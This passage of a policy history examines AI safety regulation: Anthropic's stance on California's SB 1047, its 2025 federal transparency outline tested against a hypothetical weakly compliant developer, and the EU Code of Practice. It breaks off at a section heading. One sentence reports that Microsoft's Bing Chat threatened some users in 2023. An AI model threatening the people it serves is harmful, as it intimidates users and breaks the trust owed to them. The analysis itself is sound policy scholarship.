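The August letter also angered the bill's opponents. One said the bill was an Anthropic plot and called for a boycott of the company in a post that more than 600,000 people viewed. The investor Garry Tan warned the company that its customers would notice how "decelerationist" it was, meaning eager to slow AI down. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, took Tan's remark as a threat meant to silence dissent.

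Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticized the bill from the start, made a more careful case in *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024). He found Anthropic's July letter sensible and had hoped for a compromise, but he thought the legislature had left out an important part of the proposal. As he read Anthropic's version, a developer would be liable if its safety plan was weaker than its peers' plans and a catastrophe followed. Under the final bill, the plan was only one of many things a court could consider. Ball feared that developers would in practice be liable no matter how careful they had been, especially if they released open models. He also expected the state's voluntary guidance to become rules in practice, so that the Frontier Model Division would survive "in all but name".

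His worry about open models had some basis. If someone modified such a model for less than the $10 million minimum, the original developer would remain responsible for the result and would have to take reasonable care against misuse by people it could not supervise. Mowshowitz answered in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the developer would be liable only if its own carelessness had caused or materially enabled the harm. The developer would also have no duty to shut down copies outside its control.

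The argument that the bill would hurt start-ups is weaker, because hardly any of them could spend $100 million on training a model, or even $10 million on modifying one. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who runs an AI investment fund, told KQED that the harm would be indirect, because the threat of lawsuits would discourage large companies from sharing the models that start-ups build on. He thought the amendments had improved "a very bad bill" but that it was still bad.

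### Anthropic's effect on the text and the veto

Anthropic's influence on the final text is clearest where the legislature adopted specific proposals from its July letter, such as the $10 million minimum for modified models and the clause making a protocol's quality part of the test of reasonable care. Other changes had several backers. Calvin attributed the end of the pricing rules to start-ups and larger companies, and the removal of the Frontier Model Division to people worried about overhead. The legislature went further on fines than Anthropic had asked, so the letter cannot fully explain the change that angered safety advocates most.

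There is less evidence about the veto. Newsom's stated reasons did not come from Anthropic's letters. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (2024), an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall campaign and had apparently lobbied against the bill. The post offered no direct evidence that Conway had changed the governor's mind. It counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, although it said the company had "dithered" first.

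A plain endorsement from Anthropic would probably not have changed Newsom's decision, although it would have made the bill harder to portray as ruinous for the industry. He vetoed the bill despite support from Musk and the actors' union, and despite a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favoured it by 62 percent to 25.

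## The argument that AI safety science is too young for fixed rules, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, an essay urging governments to act on catastrophic risk within eighteen months. AI models' best score on one test of real coding problems had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year, and Anthropic believed serious risks from hacking and weapons were now much closer. But it did not want legislators to write detailed safety standards in that time, because it thought the science was too young.

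Anthropic never set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the essay and the company's two letters on SB 1047 contain these steps:

1. Researchers are still working out which tests detect dangerous abilities and which safeguards work.
2. Developers understand their models better than regulators do.
3. A mistaken rule would be hard to undo and would turn people against the regulation they need.
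4. If developers publish their plans and test results, best practices will emerge, and legislators can base later rules on them.
5. The law should therefore require disclosure now and leave detailed standards until later.

Most of this is in the essay, where Anthropic called the science of risk evaluation "nascent", wanted companies to build up a public record of risks and best practices, and feared that people would associate necessary regulation with "burdensome or illogical rules". The claim about developers' knowledge comes mainly from the August letter to Newsom, in which Anthropic wrote that AI companies were "better positioned than most other actors" to find out what prevents risk. In the July letter, Anthropic (2024) had warned that detailed rules might risk "locking the industry in" to poor practices. The fifth step slightly simplifies the company's position, because Anthropic also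 wanted some incentive for developers to make their plans effective and listed fixed standards as one possibility.

The eighteen months would end in April 2026, but in August 2024 Amodei had estimated that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years. Legislators would therefore have to act before anyone knew what standards to set. Anthropic did not name a finding or event that would show the science was ready. In June 2026, it announced that it was time for binding rules.

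### How immature the science was

Anthropic's argument predates SB 1047. The company wrote in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many existing tests were limited as indicators of a model's abilities or safety.

Anthropic's best evidence came from its first year under the RSP. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company admitted that the policy was ambiguous in places and that very specific requirements on open research questions were unlikely to last. One open question was how hard testers should try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Better instructions or some extra training can reveal abilities that a simple test misses, and criminals who stole the model could use the same methods. But no clear line separates trying very hard to bring out a dangerous ability from training the model to have it, and a legislator who wanted to require thorough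 testing would have to draw one.

The policy's wording also caused trouble. It contained placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own, which Anthropic replaced with tasks it considered better. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company acknowledged that, on one reading, the policy required a formal update for such a change. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic also reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had run others without standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, that might have raised the scores slightly. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, but concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company had to track its compliance better.

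Of these lapses, the placeholder tasks best support the argument, because a law containing them would have kept the worse test in use. The late tests have nothing to do with how young the science is. A fixed rule might have prevented the company from leaving out a well-known technique.

The tests themselves also went out of date quickly. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, models matched human experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79 percent for human experts with internet access. A statute that named either test would soon have been obsolete.

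Open Philanthropy, a research funder, also worried that tests of dangerous abilities were not mature enough for their expected role. It wanted tests that could show a serious risk was present, since most could at best show that it was absent. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described the same difficulty with tests of hacking ability, while federal agencies worked towards an August deadline for a classified testing process. Legislators who insisted on waiting for tests that stay useful would still have been waiting when Anthropic called for binding rules.

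### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before legislators adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted more research on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. They also supported transparency requirements for advanced models.

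Their most original proposal was a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular ability, with suitable policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree in advance on what to do if it appeared. The RSP uses the same if-then structure for a single company.

Anthropic was fairly sure that the danger was close but unsure which safeguards would work, while the researchers wanted better evidence of the risks themselves. Both recommended transparency as an early step.

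Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can keep the evidence from ever appearing. Developers hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents may turn up in court.

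Casper and colleagues therefore separated substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accepted that limited science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argued that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since those rules would produce the missing evidence. They listed fifteen process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports, and a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

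This partly supports Anthropic's position. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule, and the immaturity of the science was a better argument against its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models than against its duties to document and report. But Anthropic had also tried to narrow the bill's whistleblower protection and relax its deadline for incident reports, and Casper and colleagues list both whistleblower protection and timely incident reports.

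They also warned against treating a good record as proof of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. The example weakens the case for Anthropic's hope that best practices will emerge from published plans. If the hypothetical Halvorsen AI, with its two-page framework, and a rival with a careful forty-page one both went years without a catastrophe, a legislator could not tell from their records which framework to copy.

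Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the seventeen researchers, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had not listed their ties to for-profit companies. A later note on the article acknowledged unlisted affiliations but gave no details. Readers had a right to know about these ties, but the ties don't show that the argument was wrong.

### "Trust but verify"

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three scholars to advise California on guardrails for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state draws on developers'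 expertise but outsiders check developers' claims.

Five of the seventeen researchers, including Li and Bommasani, worked on the report, which set a less demanding standard of evidence than their earlier article. The group counted forecasts, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that had already happened. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

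The working group agreed with Anthropic that methods for testing models were still "nascent and ad hoc", and that developers have the fullest information about their own models. But it had studied other industries that knew more than their regulators. Tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed those harms. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, oil companies modeled global warming accurately but told the public that such projections were speculative.

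The group did not accuse AI developers of similar motives, and some people who commented on its draft objected that AI companies already disclose far more. But a company's greater knowledge does little for the public if the company can choose what to share. An index the group cited gave major developers an average score of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) also warned policymakers that companies often test narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims.

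Developers also do not always know at first what their most advanced systems can do, as Pillay (2024) reported in Time. In its May 2024 reflections, Anthropic described its own testing as "likely incomplete", and in the October essay it credited the federal government with expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity. Even a developer that knows its model best may know far less than a government laboratory about the weapon that the model might help to build. In July 2024, Anthropic also told California that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks, so even a well-informed developer might not act on what it knew.

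The working group concluded that disclosure was necessary but not enough. It wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models, since many developers can ban or even sue such researchers under their terms of use. It suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct, even when the conduct breaks a company's own policy but no law. It also acknowledged the danger of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change.

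Several commenters pointed out that outside auditors had no agreed standards either. If the science is too young for a regulator to judge a safety framework, it is also too young for an auditor to judge one. An auditor can still do the narrower job of checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. One version of SB 53, California's next bill, would have required yearly audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols. A California Assembly committee noted that the requirement would start late, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Such an audit would catch a dishonest developer, but it would do little about Halvorsen, which makes few promises and keeps them.

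### Caution and the cost of a wrong rule

Young science can also be a reason for stricter rules, and Anthropic treated it that way in its own policy. In its May 2024 reflections, Anthropic promised either to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability or to act as if the model had it. A year later, it added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. But when Anthropic advised legislators, it treated the same kind of uncertainty mainly as a reason for restraint. Amodei did write in his August letter that the state of the science was also a reason to push companies to invest in safety research.

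The best defence of this difference is that a company can correct its policy far more easily than a legislature can correct a statute. Anthropic's board can amend the RSP. A change to a California law needs a majority in both houses and usually the governor's signature, and the affected companies can lobby against it.

But weak laws are also hard to replace. In 1966, the United States began requiring a mild one-line warning on cigarette packs. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the tobacco industry had lobbied for the single line, and weak federal regulation preempted stronger state efforts. Doing nothing can have lasting effects too. The internet's early designers built it for a small community of trusted users, and some of the resulting security flaws remained after it had become too widespread to redesign.

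Legislators can make mistakes easier to correct by letting an agency update the rules. The working group advised them to include ways to change a law's thresholds and even to replace the measure a threshold is based on. Anthropic had also argued for adaptable regulation, but the changes it requested to SB 1047 would have removed the agency that was to update the guidance and let the compute threshold rise but not fall.

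Apart from the opposition to SB 1047, Anthropic gave little evidence for its claim that a bad rule would discredit regulation in general. People can also get used to rules they dislike. In a 1984 poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed laws requiring seat belts, but hardly anyone disputes those laws today.

### What made fixed rules work for cars

In his August letter, Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace and automobiles. The US seat belt requirement, for example, followed years of fact-finding. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required seat belts in all new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition.

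By then, regulators could specify a finished device, the seat belt, that did not interfere with driving. Crashes were common enough for them to measure whether it saved lives. The danger also changed little from one model year to the next, so a belt that worked in 1968 would still work in 1969.

In 2024, nobody could count the catastrophes that an AI safeguard had prevented, and each generation of models could bring abilities that earlier tests did not cover. This made fixed technical rules harder to write for AI than for cars, as Anthropic argued. But the car industry never agreed that the time was right for rules, and regulators went ahead without its agreement. The working group also thought that AI was changing too fast for society to spend decades on the same debate.

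Aviation offers a better model for learning about rare disasters. NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration, so regulators can learn from mistakes that did not end in a crash. The working group recommended a similar system for AI, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms. Unlike safety frameworks alone, such reports could give legislators evidence about which safeguards fail.

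### Standards between disclosure and fixed rules

Even if nobody could have written good technical rules in 2024, the law could have required more than disclosure, because a regulator can set a goal and leave the method to the developer. Anthropic had described requirements of this kind for its own safeguards, calling them "attestation" standards. It would promise, for instance, to protect its models from non-state hackers without fixing the technical measures in advance. Before relying on the protection, it would draw up a detailed list of controls and obtain a review by disinterested experts and the approval of its board. A legislature could adopt the same approach and let someone other than the developer choose the experts.

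In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. A developer might assume that it has thought of every serious threat, that its test tasks resemble the real danger, or that its testers have brought out everything the model can do. This proposal suits a young science well because a regulator can ask why a developer trusts its chosen test without knowing which test is best.

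Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, Halvorsen would have to explain why "whatever tests it thinks appropriate" would reveal that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Any competent official could see that the explanation was missing. A developer that submitted forty pages of plausible but mistaken reasoning would be harder to assess, because an official would need expertise to find the mistake. Anthropic's doubts about inexperienced agencies would carry more weight in that case.

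Anthropic's October essay allowed for such intermediate standards, but it did not settle who should apply them, or whether to do so before a catastrophe or only afterwards.

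## Anthropic's proposal for a federal transparency standard, 2025

In 2025, Congress considered barring the states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic opposed the ban, and a few days after the Senate rejected it, the company published a two-page outline of a disclosure law. The proposed law would require developers to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic had wanted SB 1047 to do, but it left out the liability that was supposed to make developers write good ones.

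### The ten-year moratorium

The ban, usually called the moratorium, was part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters wanted to spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states.

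Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium in The New York Times on 5 June. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025) quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument", because AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. Until Congress had a plan of its own, he wrote, the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

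Amodei proposed a national disclosure rule instead of a moratorium on state AI laws. It would require developers of the most capable models to post their testing methods, risk-reduction steps and release criteria on their websites. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he also thought states could pass narrow disclosure laws in the meantime, which would give way once Congress set a national standard. Amodei and the moratorium's supporters both wanted a single national rule, but they disagreed about whether states could act before Congress wrote one.

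On the day of his essay, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, released a softer version of the moratorium. Senate rules keep most matters unrelated to the budget out of this kind of bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained that the committee avoided this restriction by making the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a further compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it and co-sponsored an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

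The result was less certain than the lopsided vote suggests. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that, after Blackburn announced the compromise, its author publicly suggested that AI safety advocates ask themselves why they kept losing "every single major policy fight". The deal collapsed less than 24 hours later. There is also little evidence that Amodei's essay decided the outcome. The Republican opponents Axios (2025) describes worried about their states' existing AI laws and about losing the broadband grants, not about catastrophic risk.

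The White House kept pressing for a single federal rule. When it published its AI Action Plan later in July, Anthropic responded in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that it shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of state laws but still opposed blocking those laws "if the federal government fails to act". In October, after administration figures and others had criticized the company, Amodei (2025) played down the disagreement in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had objected to "a single proposed amendment" and had always preferred a uniform federal approach.

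In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". A month later, he signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, recounted. In the order, he asked Kratsios and Sacks to draft a recommendation for Congress. A guest on a Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) podcast noted that the recommendation could displace state laws only if Congress enacted it.

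### The July framework

Anthropic published its proposal on 7 July 2025, three days after Trump signed the budget bill. It consisted of an announcement titled *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) and a short legal outline titled *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. The company intended it for use by Congress, a state or an international body. The outline doesn't mention preemption, so it leaves open whether a federal version would override stricter state laws.

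The outline also leaves the size thresholds blank. In the announcement, Anthropic gave examples it had discussed internally, which were annual revenue of around $100 million or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. It asked start-ups for their views. A spending test would cover a new laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research but has nothing to sell yet, whereas a revenue test would exempt it. Anthropic was far above the $100 million revenue figure; Amodei put its annualized revenue at $7 billion that October.

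Most of the remaining duties matched things that Anthropic already did.

| Proposed duty | What the outline says | Anthropic's practice at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a "Secure Development Framework" | Explain how the company assesses and reduces the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and of models acting on their own against people's intentions | The RSP, in use since 2023 |
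| Publish it | Post it on the company's website and briefly justify any redactions | The RSP was already public |
| Certify compliance | State publicly that the company is following its framework | Anthropic had disclosed some of its own lapses in 2024 |
| Publish a system card | Summarize the tests, results and safeguards when releasing a model or adding a major ability | Anthropic published test results with each major model |
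| Be truthful | Make no intentionally false or materially misleading statement about compliance | Voluntary commitments, with no AI-specific law behind them |

The framework would also have to name a responsible executive and describe how employees could raise concerns. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the developer would first have 30 days to correct them.

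In some respects, the legal requirements Anthropic proposed were weaker than its own practices. The outline does not require outside testing or capability thresholds. The RSP contains such thresholds, and Anthropic said in its response to a draft of the California working group's report that it used outside testers to supplement its own tests. The outline also omits cyberattacks, although Anthropic had cited the growing risk from hacking when it called for regulation in October 2024. Its June 2026 proposal included them.

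The proposed law would have changed more for a company that disclosed little. In the same week, Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok 4 model, apparently without any safety information, according to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*. If xAI was large enough to be covered, it would have had to publish a system card or face a penalty.

The ban on false statements was also meant to help whistleblowers. Whistleblower laws often protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. If lying about a safety framework is illegal, an employee who exposes the lie can use those protections. But an employee who thinks an honestly described plan is dangerous has no violation to report. The California working group had raised the possibility of protecting such employees too.

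The 30-day period would weaken the duty to follow the framework. A developer that promised a test, skipped it and released the model could presumably avoid a penalty by running the test within 30 days of a complaint, even though the public was already using the model. The outline doesn't say what would happen if the model then failed the test.

Anthropic argued that such a law would keep developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. The outline would require developers to keep publishing a framework, but it would also let them change the contents. It requires a process for modifying the framework and sets no limit on the modifications, so a company could remove its strictest promise and post the new version. In December, writing about California's SB 53, by then law, Anthropic made the more careful claim that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly".

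### A two-page framework that complies

Suppose a law based on the outline is in force and Halvorsen AI, a hypothetical company, earns $300 million a year. In its two-page framework, the company still mentions only biological risk and promises to run whatever tests it thinks appropriate.

As written, the framework would fall short. It doesn't specify which models it covers, which executive is responsible, how employees can raise concerns or how the document can be changed. It also omits most of the listed risks. Halvorsen could fix all this by adding a few sentences, and the document would still be two pages long.

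The testing promise is a harder case because the outline requires a description of the developer's "standards, capability evaluations, and mitigations", and an attorney general could reasonably object that "whatever tests it thinks appropriate" is not a description. So Halvorsen makes the promise more specific. Before each release, it will ask the model twenty questions about dangerous germs and a few about the other risks, and its managers will discuss the answers. It will also train the model to refuse openly malicious requests, but the framework still has no threshold.

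The next model answers eighteen of the twenty questions correctly. The managers discuss this, decide they are comfortable and release the model. Halvorsen reports all of it accurately in the system card and certifies that it followed its framework.

Halvorsen has complied, on the most natural reading of the outline. The outline sets no limit on how many correct answers a model may give, and no authority could block the model's release. A determined attorney general might try to base a case on the outline's reference to "unreasonable" risks, but the outline leaves it to the developer to explain how it will assess and reduce them.

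Halvorsen's honesty would still be useful. Without the law, people outside the company might never have known about the eighteen answers. Once they knew, customers could go elsewhere, researchers could criticize the test, and a legislator could cite the system card at a hearing, but none of this would oblige Halvorsen to change anything.

### The loss of the "harder incentives"

Anthropic had foreseen this problem a year earlier. In its letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) said that any law on the most advanced models needed "harder incentives" than public disapproval, such as liability.

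The penalties in the 2025 outline give companies a reason to be honest and to keep their promises, but not to make promises that would prevent a catastrophe. The outline also omits two powers that Anthropic had been willing to give California in 2024: to require incident reports and to act against an imminent catastrophic risk.

Without the liability clause that Anthropic had proposed in 2024, victims of a catastrophe involving Halvorsen's model would have to rely on existing injury law, though they could use the published system card as evidence. The outline does not protect developers from lawsuits, unlike the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced in June. Her bill offered developers a conditional shield from liability in return for disclosures about how they trained their models, as reported in VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers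 to list training data* (2025).

Anthropic did not explain in either July document why it left out liability. It described the proposal as an interim step until industry, governments and academics agreed on standards, which it thought might take "months to years". It also argued that rigid standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. That is a reason to keep tests out of law, but it does not explain the omission of liability, which Anthropic had recommended in 2024 as a way to encourage good practices without prescribing them.

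When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, it said it had carefully considered the lessons of SB 1047. Perhaps one lesson was that a bill that imposes liability draws too much opposition. The politics of 2025 also favoured a modest request, since Congress had just debated whether to stop states from regulating AI, and Axios described the Trump administration as uninterested in strict rules. A federal liability rule would have been a bigger step, too, because American injury law is mostly state law. But Anthropic had offered the same outline to the states, so this can't be the whole explanation.

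### Reactions and federal bills

The first reports on the framework, in Axios, Transformer and the newsletter Last Week in AI Policy, did not mention that it left out liability. Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025) called the proposal "very light on detail" but acknowledged that this was intentional. According to a post on Winsome Marketing's blog, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the proposal. The post itself expressed doubt that real transparency could come from a proposal that suited Anthropic so well.

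Libertarians had objected before the proposal's details appeared. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* predicted in June that Amodei's approach would shield Anthropic from competition. A duty that starts at $100 million in revenue would exempt most start-ups, though it could still burden a rival just above that threshold.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* later criticized his plan to start with transparency and add binding rules afterwards, calling it a "negligently risky bet". California had passed SB 53, a fairly light law, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT. The article argued that if Amodei was right that binding rules might be necessary in less than a year, there was no reason to expect legislators to produce them in time. Anthropic had argued in July 2025 that disclosures could give policymakers the evidence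 to decide whether they needed further rules, but that works only if the evidence arrives well before the danger.

The White House did not take up the proposal. Anthropic praised much of the AI Action Plan but wanted it to do more on transparency about how companies develop their models. That autumn, a bill in Congress proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* cited Amodei as part of an emerging consensus on transparency and testing, but noted that his remarks did not endorse the bill.

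Congress passed no transparency law for AI developers in 2025. In March 2026, members of both parties introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would require the largest developers to disclose how they train their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. Unlike Anthropic's outline, it would let a federal official set minimum requirements for the frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

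Other governments moved faster than the federal government. The week Anthropic announced its proposal, Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to require large developers to publish their safety protocols, and the European Union released the final draft of a code of practice that asks developers to write and follow safety frameworks.

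## The EU Code of Practice and its debt to company frameworks, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Outside experts then wrote a Code of Practice explaining how developers could meet these duties. Developers who follow its safety chapter write a framework much like the RSP. The code, published in July 2025, goes further than the disclosure law Anthropic proposed that month, because developers must also send their frameworks to a regulator, which can now fine them.

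### The duties behind the code

The main duties are in Article 55 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm, such as to public health, security or fundamental rights. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

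Article 55 doesn't mention safety frameworks or capability thresholds. Until the EU has a formal technical standard, developers may use a code of practice to show that they comply. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says signatories enjoy a presumption of conformity, but under Article 55 only a formal standard creates one. A developer that refuses to sign has the same duties and must convince the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it meets them by other means.

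Letting the drafting fail would not have helped developers either, because under Article 56 the Commission could have written common rules itself if the code was inadequate or not ready by August 2025.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

Nine experts drafted the chapter, led by Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory starts by writing a framework. The framework sets out when the company will run extra tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and when it expects to reach the next level. Within five business days of approving the framework, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these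 models. At least once a year, the company reviews whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

The company then identifies the risks of each model. Every signatory has to consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

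It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or democratic processes, and decide whether its model poses them.

For each risk, the company tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must try to bring out dangerous abilities at least as skilfully as the relevant criminals could. Anthropic had found it hard to say how much effort was enough, and the code deals with this by setting a goal and leaving the method open. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", so the code does not impose the numerical risk limits that Siméon Campos wanted in 2023.

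The company compares its estimate with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's abilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company also adds a safety margin, in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, points out that companies choose how much risk to accept but can't raise the limit when a release is due.

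The Code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Security measures must protect against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from the security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model that has already gone through this process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

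Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Anthropic had asked California to allow 15 days for every incident.

The code is weaker on public disclosure than a transparency mandate. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public gets much less than the AI Office does.

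### What came from company policies

The chapter never names the RSP or any other company's framework, but its central steps closely follow Anthropic's 2023 policy.

| Feature | RSP, 2023 | Safety and Security chapter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | AI Safety Levels, based on a model's abilities | Risk tiers, based on a model's abilities |
| When to test | After every fourfold increase in effective compute | At points the company chooses and justifies, with a full assessment before release |
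| Margin for error | Tests trigger at about a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute | A safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | Do not proceed until the risks are acceptable |
| Exception for reckless rivals | Yes, in an extreme emergency | None |
| Changes to the document | Board approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A record of what changed and why, with a copy to the AI Office |
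| Outside enforcement | None | The Commission can enforce the underlying duties |

Anthropic wrote that the EU frameworks "build upon" its RSP. The company had an interest in saying so, but others have made a similar point. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, wrote that the frameworks of Anthropic and 11 other companies served as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York rules. They thanked Markus Anderljung, one of the chapter's nine drafters, for comments on their article, though this doesn't mean he endorsed the claim. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, also found risk tiers in both a draft of the code and companies' policies.

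The drafters could therefore have taken the design from several companies. But the chapter's duties to report incidents and protect models come from the Act itself, and the chapter also covers manipulation, for which the RSP had no category.

The code has since begun to influence the company frameworks it drew on. In August 2025, METR, which had helped to invent the RSP, published a template framework based mainly on the code and secondarily on existing company policies (METR, 2025). Williams and Freund judged that the risk reports Anthropic introduced in its 2026 rewrite of the RSP contain broadly the same information as the code's model reports. The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, while the code kept its rule against proceeding when risks are unacceptable.

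### How the drafts changed

More than 1,400 stakeholders took part in the consultation. According to Deloitte, disagreements among them delayed the code by two months. According to the third draft, published in March 2025, the revision concentrated on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text (European Commission, 2025). Developers had good reason to welcome this, although simplifying the text did not necessarily weaken it.

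The scope of "systemic risk" also caused considerable tension, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Some wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention to harms such as violations of fundamental rights. The final text is a compromise that favours the first group. Risks to fundamental rights are among the broad types companies must consider, but they hardly appear in the four compulsory risks.

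Industry gained from this outcome because the companies' own frameworks also focused on extreme dangers. But many AI safety researchers wanted the same focus for their own reasons, so the outcome alone can't show whose arguments prevailed.

According to the legal information service Lexis+, a draft of the Code that circulated before the original May deadline already let companies choose their own level of acceptable risk. This freedom was therefore not a last-minute concession.

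### Who signed and why

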